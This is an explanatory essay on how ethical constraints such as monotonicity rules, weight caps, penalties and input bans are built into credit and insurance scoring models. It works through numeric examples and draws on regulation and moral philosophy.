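# Building ethical constraints into predictive models, and what they can guarantee

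## Scores, training and the people who set the rules

A predictive model is a rule that takes recorded facts about a person or case and returns a number, called a score, which estimates something nobody yet knows, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a student will pass the bar exam, or how soon a patient will need a transplant. Programmers usually fit these rules by computer to records of past cases, and lenders, insurers, hospitals and universities act on the scores. An ethical constraint is a condition placed on the model for moral reasons, regardless of its effect on accuracy. Some of these conditions are law. A US lender, for example, may not take an applicant's race into account at all. Others are policy, such as the American practice of giving sicker patients higher scores for organ transplants. The methods for building constraints into models come from statistics and machine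 learning, but choosing which constraints to impose is an ethical question.

An imaginary lender scores each applicant for a small personal loan on four inputs, the recorded facts that its model may use: income, months behind on existing payments, years of credit history, and age. Age is a protected attribute, a trait that law or ethics singles out for special treatment. Years of credit history is a permitted input, but it is also a proxy for age because it carries information about age. For example, nobody aged 24 has thirty years of credit history.

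### How a model learns a score

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers whose outcomes it already knows. Each record has a label, the outcome the model learns to predict, which is 1 if the borrower repaid in full within two years and 0 if not. The modeler, the person or team that builds the model, also chooses a loss, a formula that measures how far each score is from its label. A common loss is the squared difference between the two. A score of 0.9 then gives a loss of 0.01 for a borrower who repaid and 0.81 for one who did not. Training searches for the scoring rule with the smallest total loss over the past cases.

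With only one input, months behind, the search is easy enough to do on paper:

| Months behind | Past borrowers | Repaid | Score with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 720 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 150 | 105 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 3 or more | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |

Everyone in a row gets the same score, and the score that minimizes squared loss is the share of people in that row who repaid. The total loss is then 115.90. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, likewise describe the ideal score as a statistical lookup table that gives the frequency of the outcome for each setting of the inputs.

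The lookup table stops working with all four inputs. Twenty income bands, seven values for months behind, thirty for years of history and sixty for age make 252,000 cells, but the lender has only a thousand borrowers, so most cells are empty. The modeler therefore picks a family of functions (weighted sums, sets of decision trees or neural networks) and uses training to find the function in that family with the lowest loss. That function fills the empty cells by extending patterns from the cells that have data.

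Odd scores tend to come from parts of the data with few examples. The last row of the table covers ten people, six of whom happened to repay, so the model gives someone three months behind a higher score than someone two months behind. The same thing happens with real records. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) trained a model on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card users. Only 122 training examples were three or more months overdue, and the model predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months late than among people two or three months late.

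### From score to decision

The lender still needs a threshold, the score above which it lends. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, derive it from the money at stake. Let p be the probability that the applicant repays, α the lender's profit if they do, β its loss if they default, and γ what it could earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending has an expected value of pα − (1 − p)β. The lender does better by lending when that exceeds γ, which rearranges to

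p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

If a repaid loan earns the lender $400, a default costs it $600 and the alternative use of the money brings $60, the threshold probability of repayment is 660/1,000, or 0.66. A threshold of one half, which many people assume is natural, is right only in special cases, such as when both kinds of mistake cost the same.

Now suppose the lender raises its interest rate, so that a repaid loan earns $600. The threshold drops to 660/1,200, or 0.55. At 0.66 the odd score in the last row did no harm, because applicants two months behind and applicants three months behind both fell short. At 0.55 the lender turns down the person who is two months behind and lends to the person who is three months behind. Nobody at the lender decided on that policy. (The arithmetic also flatters the lender. It treats p as fixed, and a dearer loan is presumably harder to repay. The standard theory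 of classification rests on the same assumption, that acting on a prediction does not change the outcome, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that practice often violates it.)

### Who makes which choice

The decision-maker is the person or body that acts on the score and answers for the decision, in this case the lender's managers. Scantamburlo and colleagues give this role the choice of what to predict, which groups to protect, which fairness condition to apply and how much profit to give up for it. The decision-maker should also set the threshold, since it depends on α, β and γ, which are facts about the business. The modeler should give the decision-maker a probability for each applicant, or a score and a way to convert it into one, along with an account of how well the model performs. A bare yes or no would be of little use, because the modeler usually does not know the costs that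 determine the threshold. There is also a moral reason for this division, which is that a modeler often lacks both the knowledge of context and the competence to decide which groups need protection.

The modeler usually chooses the inputs, the loss and the family of functions. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues stress the importance of the choices people make at the start about whom to include in the data, which outcome represents the goal, and which candidate inputs to collect. A manager can ask for "good workers" without defining the term, but whoever builds the model has to choose a recorded quantity to represent it. They also point out that people do much less than outsiders imagine to decide which candidate inputs end up in the model, because the training procedure makes that selection. This is how the lender got a score of 0.60 that no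 one wanted. The purpose of a constraint is to put human judgment back into this step, which people otherwise leave to the training procedure.

Real offices don't divide neatly into two roles. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on an ethnography of a corporate data science team, which found that project managers, product designers and business analysts shape the work as much as data scientists do. *Tempo* (2025) describes a project to match would-be borrowers with car dealers. The teams revised their idea of a "good match" several times, after data turned out to be missing and after business analysts saw early results and suggested other sources. The label can therefore result from negotiations that aren't visible in the finished model, and it carries value judgments of its own.

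Regulators make some of these choices. In US lending, the main rules on discrimination are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Section 1002.6, *Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, bars creditors from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, except where other law permits or requires it. Lenders may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many points for their age as the most favored younger group.

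Regulators also change the rules. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to its page on *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under that test, a lender's policy could break the law because of its results alone, even if it mentioned no protected trait. The change took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office. A model that ignores race but turns down one racial group far more often now faces less scrutiny under this regulation than it did a year ago, unless someone deliberately designed or used its inputs as proxies for race.

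The people a model scores have a claim to a say in it, but they usually choose nothing about it. Under Regulation B, a credit applicant can ask the lender to consider information showing that a credit history misrepresents them. This lets applicants correct the facts that go into the score, but not change the label, the loss or the threshold.

### What a constraint does to training

Without constraints, training may return any rule in the chosen family. An ethical constraint removes some of those rules, and training looks for the rule with the lowest loss among those that remain. Modelers can enforce the constraint strictly or only penalize violations.

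In the lender's table, suppose the managers require that the score never rise as months behind increase. The rule that gives 0.50 for two months and 0.60 for three is no longer allowed. The best remaining rule gives both rows the same score, 0.52, because 26 out of 50 repaid. Total loss rises from 115.90 to 115.98, or by less than 0.1 percent. At a threshold of 0.55, the lender now refuses both applicants.

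A constraint can never lower the minimum loss on the training data, because it only removes models from the search. The increase is often small, though, because many different models do almost equally well. Statisticians call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as every model whose objective, loss plus any penalty for complexity, is within a small tolerance of the best, typically a drop in accuracy of 1 to 3 percent. If a model in that set satisfies the constraint, the decision-maker can impose it with little loss of accuracy.

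A constraint may even improve accuracy on new cases, by stopping the model from copying noise. Wang and Gupta's results on credit data are mixed. With two inputs and one constraint, accuracy on borrowers the model had not seen rose from 81.55 to 81.60 percent, a negligible change. With 24 inputs and six constraints, it fell from 82.02 to 80.86 percent. They attribute the fall to chance because accuracy in training barely moved. They may be right, but the test set held about 6,000 people, so the fall represents some 70 extra mistakes, which is a lot to attribute to chance.

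The lender could adopt all four main kinds of constraint. An input ban prevents the model from using a named input, such as age. A direction constraint, which statisticians call a monotonicity constraint, requires that the score never rise when the number of months behind increases and income, credit history and age stay fixed. A weight constraint requires that one input never outweigh another, for instance that income never move the score more than the payment record does. A group constraint sets a condition on results, for instance that the lender approve applicants aged 62 and over at least as often as younger ones.

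Regulation B bans the use of race and places something close to a direction constraint on age. Wang and Gupta call direction constraints deontological, a term for ethics based on rules, and group constraints consequentialist, since those depend on outcomes. A direction constraint holds for every possible applicant, but a group constraint can hold this year and fail the next because different people applied.

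### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* provides terms for describing how far a model that obeys an ethical rule is itself ethical. Moor counts software as well as hardware as robots and sorts them by their relation to ethics. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally, as a watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's example is the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in varied situations, work out what to do and resolve conflicts between principles. It acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", a contrast that goes back to Kant. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness,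 intentionality and free will.

Wang and Gupta place their constrained models among the implicit agents, and the lender's table shows why that is right. After training with the constraint, the model consists of four numbers, 0.90, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.52. A reader can check that they never rise, but the model does not contain the principle "do not reward people for falling further behind". The managers held that principle, and the modeler turned it into a condition on the search, which produced numbers that satisfy it.

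Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) give a more precise definition in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*. An agent meets an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate it. Designers typically ensure this by removing the unethical options. For the lender's model, training removes whole scoring rules. A model that training only discouraged from violating the constraint does not meet this definition, unless a check of the finished model shows that it never violates it.

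They also object that Moor leaves the word "ethical" undefined and makes the distinction depend on a machine's internal logic, which outsiders can seldom inspect in complex systems. Neither objection matters much here, because the expectation is a single precise condition, and anyone who can query the model can look for violations by changing one input and watching the score. Moor himself wrote in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

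Moor thought that to aim for implicit agency is "to be content with too little". Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) hold that implicit agents are clearly better to build where possible, because people can evaluate the machine's moral choices during construction and give assurances about them. They would turn to explicit agents only where the setting is too complex or unpredictable. For a model with four inputs and a fixed rule, Dennis and Slavkovik seem to have the stronger argument. Responsibility is also easier to trace. If the lender's model scored someone higher for being later, that would be a defect, like a toaster that shocks its owner, and the people who built or approved the model would be to blame.

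Moor's dissatisfaction has more force when the rule itself gives the wrong result. Suppose an applicant is three months behind because an employer's payroll system failed. The constrained model cannot recognize that the reason for the rule is absent. Someone at the lender has to notice this and have the authority to set the score aside.

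## How a constraint differs from a goal and a penalty

A modeler who strictly enforces the lender's rule about months behind might get the same model from the present data as one who only penalizes violations. The two methods can produce different models when the data change.

Let f be a scoring rule, L(f) its total loss on past cases, and g(f) a number that is zero or less when f meets the condition and positive when f breaks it. The objective is whatever quantity training makes as small as possible. Under a hard constraint, training solves

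minimize L(f) subject to g(f) ≤ 0.

No rule with a positive g(f) is admissible, however small its loss. Under a penalty, training solves

minimize L(f) + λ × max(0, g(f)).

The term max(0, g(f)) is the size of the violation, and the modeler picks λ (lambda), the amount each unit of violation adds to the loss. Training can still choose any rule, and it accepts a violation whenever that lowers the loss by more than the penalty adds. A goal has no threshold. If a lender made lending to older applicants a goal, it would approve as many of them as its budget allowed, whereas a constraint would only set a minimum.

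### One weight and one cap

Suppose training has a single number to choose, the weight w that the score puts on income. The loss is (w − 3)², so the data alone would set w at 3. The managers want w to be at most 1. The hard constraint gives w = 1, with a loss of 4. With a penalty of λ per unit above 1, the answer depends on λ and on the data:

| Method | w when the data favor 3 | w when the data favor 5 |
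|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Penalty, λ = 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Penalty, λ = 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard constraint | 1 | 1 |

Above the cap of 1, the total to minimize is (w − 3)² + λ(w − 1), which is smallest at w = 3 − λ/2. Setting λ to 4 therefore brings w down to the cap. A larger λ changes nothing, because the penalty is zero at the cap and below it. Suppose records of new borrowers then move the best fit from 3 to 5. The total is now smallest at w = 5 − λ/2, so the same λ of 4 gives w = 3, which is above the cap. The modeler would have to raise λ to 8 to bring w back to 1.

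Economists would call 4 and 8 the shadow prices of the cap, meaning the rates at which the minimum loss falls as the managers relax it. If they raise the cap from 1 to 1.01, the minimum loss falls from 4 to 3.9601, or about 4 per unit. In a problem with this simple bowl shape, a penalty enforces the cap as long as λ is at least the shadow price. The shadow price changes with the data, however. If the data favored 0.7, the cap would make no difference and its shadow price would be zero. The shadow price is still worth reporting to the managers because it measures how fast the loss would fall if they relaxed the cap.

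The shape of the penalty also affects the result. Many modelers penalize the square of the excess, because a smooth function is easier to minimize. The solution is then w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 1.4 when λ is 4 and 1.02 when λ is 99. As λ grows, w approaches 1 but never reaches it.

### The case against fixed penalties

In deep learning, modelers often simplify the penalty further by adding λ × g(f) to the loss without the max, which also rewards a model for going below the limit. In the example, only λ = 4 then gives the right answer. At λ = 6, the weight on income drops to zero and the lender's loss is 9, although the limit can be met with a loss of 4.

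Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this shortcut is the wrong default for any non-negotiable requirement. They exempt penalties on the violation alone, the kind in the table. Part of their case is mathematical. If a modeler minimizes cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. If the modeler instead adds c × sin(x) to the objective, every c below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin(x) is twice the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, the worst point for the original objective. No value of c gives π/6, because the sum curves downward and its lowest point is always at one end. A penalty on the excess alone does give π/6, but only when λ is at least 1.73, three times the shadow price of 0.58. So in problems without a simple bowl shape, which include nearly all neural networks, even a modeler who knew the shadow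 price would not know how large a penalty is enough.

Ramirez and colleagues also tested a classifier that had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70 percent. They first tried 20 fixed penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 percent or more. They then tried the Lagrangian method, which raises the coefficient during training while the model breaks the constraint and lowers it when the model has room to spare. It brought the average to the target with 15 of the 20 settings they tried. It reached 84 percent accuracy, against 74 percent for the fixed coefficient that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed coefficient that worked, so the ten-point gap is better evidence that a good coefficient is hard to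 find than that penalties perform worse.

In the capped-weight example, the Lagrangian method starts with λ = 0, which gives w = 3. That is 2 over the cap, so the method adds 2 to λ, and w falls to 2. That is 1 over, so λ rises to 3 and w falls to 1.5. The next step gives λ = 3.5 and w = 1.25, and the values approach λ = 4 and w = 1. If the best fit moves to 5, the same procedure approaches λ = 8 without anyone having to work out the new value. In two of the reported tests, the extra computing was about 5 percent and under 2 percent per training run.

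Their argument about accountability is most relevant to ethical rules. "The weight on income is at most 1" is true or false of a finished model, so people can check it and dispute it, and anyone who relaxes it has to change the stated number. Lowering λ from 4 to 3 also relaxes the rule, since w rises to 1.5, but this looks like routine tuning. This is a good argument against penalties that nobody reports. It is weaker against a lender that publishes the cap, trains with a penalty, measures the result and retrains if w is too high.

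Ramirez and colleagues discuss several objections themselves. A penalty suits a preference with no natural threshold, because a hard limit would be arbitrary. Constrained training of neural networks can oscillate or diverge. A model can also satisfy a constraint on the training data and violate it on new cases, though they answer that penalties do no better. That is fair, but the problem arises only for constraints that depend on the data, such as one on an average across applicants. The cap on w constrains the model itself, so it holds for every applicant.

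### Side constraints and duties that yield

Moral philosophers have long argued about the same choice. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, put the two sides in the notation of machine learning. Under consequentialism, a person should pick the available action whose consequences have the greatest value. Deontological theories first exclude some of the available actions.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, called rules of the second kind side constraints. People may pursue their goals, but only through actions that violate nobody's rights. He contrasted side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", whose goal is to minimize total rights violations. Suppose a mob is rampaging over a crime, and an official could calm it by knowingly punishing an innocent person. If that would prevent worse violations by the mob, a utilitarianism of rights requires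 the punishment, while a side constraint forbids it even then.

Nozick also describes something very like a penalty. In his example, someone borrows a tool on the condition that they not use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a specified amount. The object is then not completely the borrower's to use, he writes, but it is still a tool. It stops being a tool in that respect only if nobody may override the constraint. By this reasoning, a lender that trains with a penalty may give up its applicants' protection when the gain is large enough.

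Nozick bases constraints that nobody may override on the separateness of persons. He argues that no larger social being suffers the loss and enjoys the gain, so sacrificing one person for others simply uses that person. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, objects that the discussion moves without justification from "to some extent" to "entirely". The objection seems partly right, because the separateness of persons could give rights a great deal of weight without making them impossible to outweigh. Nozick left open whether people may break side constraints to avert "catastrophic moral horror".

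In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) gave the best-known account of duties that can be outweighed, which he called prima facie duties. He rejected Kant's view that duties such as keeping promises may never be broken to relieve distress. He also rejected G. E. Moore's view that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. In his view, if you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, you should break the promise. If breaking it would produce exactly as much good as keeping it, you should keep it. So a promise has weight apart from its results, though stronger considerations can override it.

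This is close to a penalty with a finite λ, except that a modeler fixes λ before any case comes up. Ross sets no fixed rates for trading one duty against another, and expects people to study each situation until they form a "considered opinion" about which duty is more pressing. When the best fit moved from 3 to 5, a penalty let the weight on income triple automatically. A follower of Ross would want someone to look at the new data and ask whether the reason for the cap still held.

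### Can every rule become a goal?

Some philosophers hold that rules and goals differ little, because a rule can be rewritten as a goal, a move they call consequentializing. To do this, *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore, 2007) takes whatever a rule-based theory counts as relevant to whether an act is right and counts it as relevant to how good the outcome is. If the theory forbids breaking promises, outcomes in which you break a promise rank lower.

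The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* presents the most ambitious version of the argument, which it credits to Jamie Dreier among others. Its first premise is that every plausible rule-based theory has a goal-based counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible world. Its second is that two theories whose verdicts necessarily agree are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If both premises hold, constraints and goals differ only in notation.

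The cap on w is a useful test of the first premise. A penalty of 4 gives the same result as the constraint when the data favor w = 3 but a different one when they favor w = 5, so it is not a true counterpart. A penalty of 18 matches the constraint as long as the data never favor a w above 10. To match it in every possible case, we need either an infinite λ or a ranking that puts every w of 1 or less above every w greater than 1 and only then compares losses. That ranking exists, so the premise passes this test, but whoever writes the ranking has to know the constraint already and copy it in.

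Nozick noted that one could rewrite a constraint as a goal by giving infinite negative weight to one's own violations of rights, but he called such devices "gimmicky". He also cited a textbook on replacing a constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones, which is what a modeler does by raising the penalty weight λ step by step. How serious Nozick's objection is depends on why someone wants to rewrite the constraint. Seth Lazar, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, rewrites his own rule-based theory as a goal only so that he can apply decision theory to it under uncertainty. A modeler who codes a constraint as a very large penalty because the software can only minimize has a similar practical reason.

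Others want the goal-based version to be a better theory, so they need an independent reason for the ranking. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If the goal is to minimize broken promises, Abe should break his. To reach the ordinary verdict that he should keep it, the theory has to use Abe's own ranking, in which breaking his promise is worse than two other people breaking theirs. Defenders say this ranking is not ad hoc, because people have a special responsibility for their own actions.

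The second premise is harder to accept. Two lenders could keep w at 1 in every possible case, one because it regards the cap as binding and the other because it attaches an infinite penalty to exceeding it. Their models would be identical. Critics say that the explanations would still differ, and that the goal-based one reverses the order of explanation. The early critics E. F. Carritt and Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, it is only because breaking a promise is wrong. Christopher Howard (2021) adds that someone who refuses to kill one person to save five should be thinking of the victim, while the rewritten theory appeals to a self-indulgent wish for clean hands. Defenders reply that respect for the victim can explain why one ought to prefer the outcome in which one does not kill.

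Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks the more important question is whether we should rewrite a rule as a goal, assuming we can. A lender has a practical reason to keep it as a rule. Its managers will someday have to decide whether the cap still makes sense, and a record of why they adopted it will help them more than an infinite penalty in the training code.

### When two constraints conflict

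Campbell Brown (2011) gives another argument against the first premise. A set of rules can forbid every available option, but a goal always permits something, because an ordinary ranking of a few options has at least one that no other option beats. Dreier answers that a theory that forbids everything is implausible anyway. Martin Peterson answers that the ranking could run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each option is beaten by another. Brown denies that a consequentialist can use a ranking of that kind.

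Modelers can also face constraints that conflict. Suppose the lender's managers require that the score never rise with months behind, and also that every score equal the repayment rate on record. Those rates are 0.50 for borrowers two months behind and 0.60 for those further behind, so the second rule requires the score to rise where the first forbids it. Each rule is reasonable alone, but no model satisfies both.

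When hard constraints contradict each other, the contradiction can be detected because no model satisfies them all, and some algorithms are designed to report that they found no model. With penalties, training always returns a model. In the earlier example, the income weight w was capped at 1 and the data favored 3. Suppose a second manager insists on a weight of at least 2. If the penalty is 10 per unit for breaking either rule, training returns w = 2, which breaks the cap. If the penalty for breaking the cap rises to 16 and the other stays at 10, training returns w = 1, which breaks the second manager's rule. With a cap penalty of 13, it returns w = 1.5, which breaks both. The output doesn't show that the rules conflict, and the modeler has settled the managers' disagreement by choosing λ.

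The Lagrangian method falls between these. As long as the two rules conflict, the two excesses add up to at least 1 at every step, so the coefficients keep growing. Ramirez and colleagues note that a coefficient that never stops growing is often a sign that no model can meet the constraint.

The managers must then either drop one rule, rank the two so that training satisfies the first exactly and the second as closely as it can, or decline to use a model. In the lender's table, putting the direction rule first gives 0.52 for both rows, and putting the accuracy rule first brings back the odd scores of 0.50 and 0.60. A person can usually obey a list of prohibitions by doing nothing, and the lender's nearest equivalent is to leave the model switched off and have its staff decide.

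### Choosing among permitted models

Suppose instead that many models satisfy all the constraints. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, point out that a constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted option to another. Their example is a man whose diet forbids added sugar. As long as he avoids it, the diet has no bearing on what he eats. A model that gave every applicant the same score would satisfy a ban on using age and the rule about months behind, and so would a carefully fitted one. Only the loss determines which of them is chosen.

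Because training picks the model with the lowest loss among those the constraint allows, the result tends to sit right at the limit. The income weight came out at exactly 1. In the lender's table, the rule that the score never rise produced equal scores for two and three months behind, which only just satisfies the rule. A manager who thinks the later payer should score lower would have to require a minimum gap, and training would probably return exactly that gap. Laufer and colleagues describe a housing developer who must include some rent-stabilized units and builds the minimum number to maximize profit. Card and Smith similarly expect banks to pursue their own interests while respecting the letter of lending laws.

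A value can be the goal instead of a constraint. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private companies could maximize profit subject to a required level of service in low-income neighborhoods, or a public agency could maximize access subject to a budget. Both arrangements involve the same two values, but they can lead to very different levels of service. It can also be a mistake to make a value the goal when it should be a constraint. A carmaker whose only objective was safety would keep its cars off the road.

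A decision-maker can also combine a constraint with a penalty. Suppose the managers want as little weight on income as is reasonable, and never more than 1. They can keep the cap and add a penalty of 1 for every unit of w, including the units below the cap. If the best fit to the data is w = 1.2, the cap alone gives w = 1, and the cap and penalty together give 0.7. If the best fit is w = 3, the penalty alone would give 2.5, but the cap limits w to 1.

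## Forbidding an input

If the managers lowered the cap on the income weight from 1 to 0, the score could no longer use income, which would be an input ban. An input ban is the easiest ethical constraint to build, because the modeler only has to delete a column from the data before training. US law imposes several besides the ban on race in lending. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) lists marital status, occupation and employment history among the facts that credit-scoring companies may not use. It is harder to say what a ban achieves, because people who ask for one may want different things from it.

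### What a ban could mean

Let x be a person's permitted inputs and z their value of the forbidden input, Z. A model never reads Z if its score formula contains x but not z. The score does not depend on Z if any two possible people with the same x get the same score, whatever their z. The score carries no information about Z if its distribution is the same for every value of z, so that knowing a person's score doesn't help in guessing their z.

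If a model never reads Z, its score does not depend on Z, but a model can also read Z without its score depending on it. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) gives the example of a model that awards a bonus to any employee who is male and met their goals, or female and met their goals. The formula mentions sex twice, but the bonus goes to everyone who met their goals. A reviewer who rejected any formula that mentions sex would reject this harmless rule.

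A model that never reads Z can still produce scores that reveal a lot about it. Fagan (2025) describes a lending algorithm that ignores race but turns applicants down because of the high school they attended, and a promotion algorithm that ignores sex but penalizes paternity leave. Both obey a ban on the protected input, but only in the narrowest sense. A modeler who wants a stronger guarantee needs to know what happens to an input's weight after the input is deleted.

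### Where the weight goes

An imaginary car insurer predicts each driver's claims for the coming year from two facts. X is 1 if the driver parks on the street and 0 if they use a garage. Z is 1 if the driver belongs to a protected group and 0 otherwise. In hundreds of dollars, claims are exactly 2X + 3Z. Street parking therefore adds $200, and membership in the group adds $300 for reasons the insurer does not record, such as heavier traffic where most members live. Half of all drivers belong to the group. Of these, 80 percent park on the street, compared with 20 percent of other drivers. A thousand drivers then divide as follows:

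| Parking | In the group? | Drivers | Claims per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage | No | 400 | $0 |
| Garage | Yes | 100 | $300 |
| Street | No | 100 | $200 |
| Street | Yes | 400 | $500 |

A model trained on both inputs recovers the formula and makes no errors. If the insurer bans Z, the best score for everyone who parks on the street is their average claim, $440, because 400 of them have claims of $500 and 100 have claims of $200. The best score for garage users is $60. In hundreds of dollars, the new score is 0.6 + 3.8X. The coefficient on X rises from 2 to 3.8, although street parking still adds only $200 to anyone's claims.

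Economists call this increase omitted-variable bias. It equals the coefficient on the missing input multiplied by the average change in that input per unit of the remaining one. Here group members make up 80 percent of street parkers and 20 percent of garage users, a difference of 0.6, so the coefficient on X becomes 2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, call the extra 1.8 a proxy effect. It appears if and only if Z helps to predict the outcome and X is correlated with Z.

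The 100 drivers who park on the street but are not in the group lose the most. They cost $200 each but get a score of $440, because most drivers who park on the street are members. The 100 members with garages cost $300 each and get a score of $60.

Yang and Dobbie give an example of predicting whether defendants will fail to appear in court. In their hypothetical population of 50 Black and 50 white defendants, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. A record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk when the model uses race as an input, and 70.7 points when it doesn't. The extra 16.6 points apply to anyone with a record, so they affect more Black defendants than white ones.

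Yang and Dobbie argue that banning X as well fails in practice, because nearly every useful input in the United States is correlated with race. The insurer in the example would have no inputs left and would have to charge everyone $250. The criminal justice risk assessments they surveyed don't exclude every correlated input, and no clear principle determines which ones they keep. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, leaves out education, socioeconomic status and neighborhood, but every tool in the survey uses some measure of past crime.

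Software can help find proxies, but it cannot decide which ones to remove. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a procedure that detects where a model uses a strong predictor of a protected attribute and repairs the model, but only where a "normative judgment oracle" deems that use inappropriate. The paper is right to leave that step open, because in practice a person has to judge whether, for example, street parking is a fair reason to charge more.

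### Averaging the input out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a remedy that uses the forbidden input in training. As Yang and Dobbie explain the method, the modeler first trains with Z included, which gives 2X + 3Z, and then replaces each person's z with the population average, which is 0.5 here. The score becomes 2X + 1.5, or $350 for street parking and $150 for a garage. The coefficient on X stays at 2, and two drivers who park the same way still get the same score.

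A plain ban and averaging out weight the two groups differently. Among street parkers, the best estimate is $500 for members and $200 for everyone else. A ban weights these estimates by each group's share of street parkers, which gives 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 200 = $440. In effect, it uses parking to predict each driver's group. Averaging out uses the same weights for everyone, whatever their x, which gives 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 200 = $350. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) gives the general version for insurers. It calls the result of a plain ban the "unawareness price" and credits the averaged "discrimination-free price" to Lindholm and colleagues (2022).

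Each choice reduces accuracy. In the next table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared error, and the gap is the difference in average score between group members and other drivers.

| Rule | Garage score | Street score | Typical error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use both inputs | $0 or $300 | $200 or $500 | $0 | $420 |
| Ban Z | $60 | $440 | $120 | $228 |
| Average Z out | $150 | $350 | $150 | $120 |
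| Ban both X and Z | $250 | $250 | $225 | $0 |

Pope and Sydnor claim that their method maintains accuracy relative to an outright restriction on contentious inputs such as zip codes and credit scores. In the example, their method has an error of $150, compared with $225 under such a restriction. Banning Z alone gives a smaller error of $120. On the training data, their method cannot be more accurate than this plain ban, which already finds the most accurate score computable from X.

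Averaging out also leaves a gap of $120, because members do park on the street more often. The method removes the part of X's weight that stands in for Z, but it does not test whether X is a fair input. This matters most when X reflects bias. Yang and Dobbie note that biased policing can affect who has a criminal record, and a model that averages out race still counts the record.

The modeler must also choose what mix of groups to average over. In this example, the choice only shifts every score by the same amount. But if street parking cost group members an extra $100, the averaged coefficient on X would be 2.5 with an even mix and 2 if the modeler treated everyone as a non-member. Yang and Dobbie offer treating everyone as a non-member as a second remedy. Their minorities-as-whites algorithm is trained only on white people's records and then used to score everyone. On New York City pretrial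 data, both methods led to substantially fewer Black defendants in detention than commonly used algorithms did.

Averaging out Z is possible only if someone has recorded it. The Experian credit files that Albanesi and Vamossy used contain no sex or marital status and locate borrowers only by zip code. A lender with data like that can obey a ban on using Z but cannot average it out.

Auditors can use the same comparison to look for proxies. Colorado and New York now require firms to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) fit quoted prices to the legitimate rating factors twice, once without the protected attribute and once with it, and check whether the weight on a factor shifts. The standard formula for testing the shift flagged none of 34 auto insurers in Illinois. They argue that this formula overstates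 the uncertainty because it treats the two fits as independent, although both use the same prices. With their correction, the shift was statistically significant for all 34 insurers and large enough to matter for 16. The data were zip-code figures with an estimated measure of race, so Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration, not a verdict on any company.

This test is not enough when an auditor applies it to prices alone. The imaginary insurer's price after the ban is exactly 0.6 + 3.8X, so adding Z to the fit changes nothing and the insurer passes. The auditor also needs the claims to discover that street parking costs $200, not $380.

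### When one input implies another

So far X and Z have been related only on average, so every combination of the two can occur. Sometimes, however, one input logically implies the other. Cooper and Bousdira imagine a law that lets only women take three months of parental leave, and a model that uses sex and leave to decide who gets a bonus. Suppose the model denies a bonus to a woman who took the leave. To show that her sex made the difference, a tester would need to compare her with a man who took the same leave. No such man can exist, so the test finds nothing, even if the model denies bonuses to all women.

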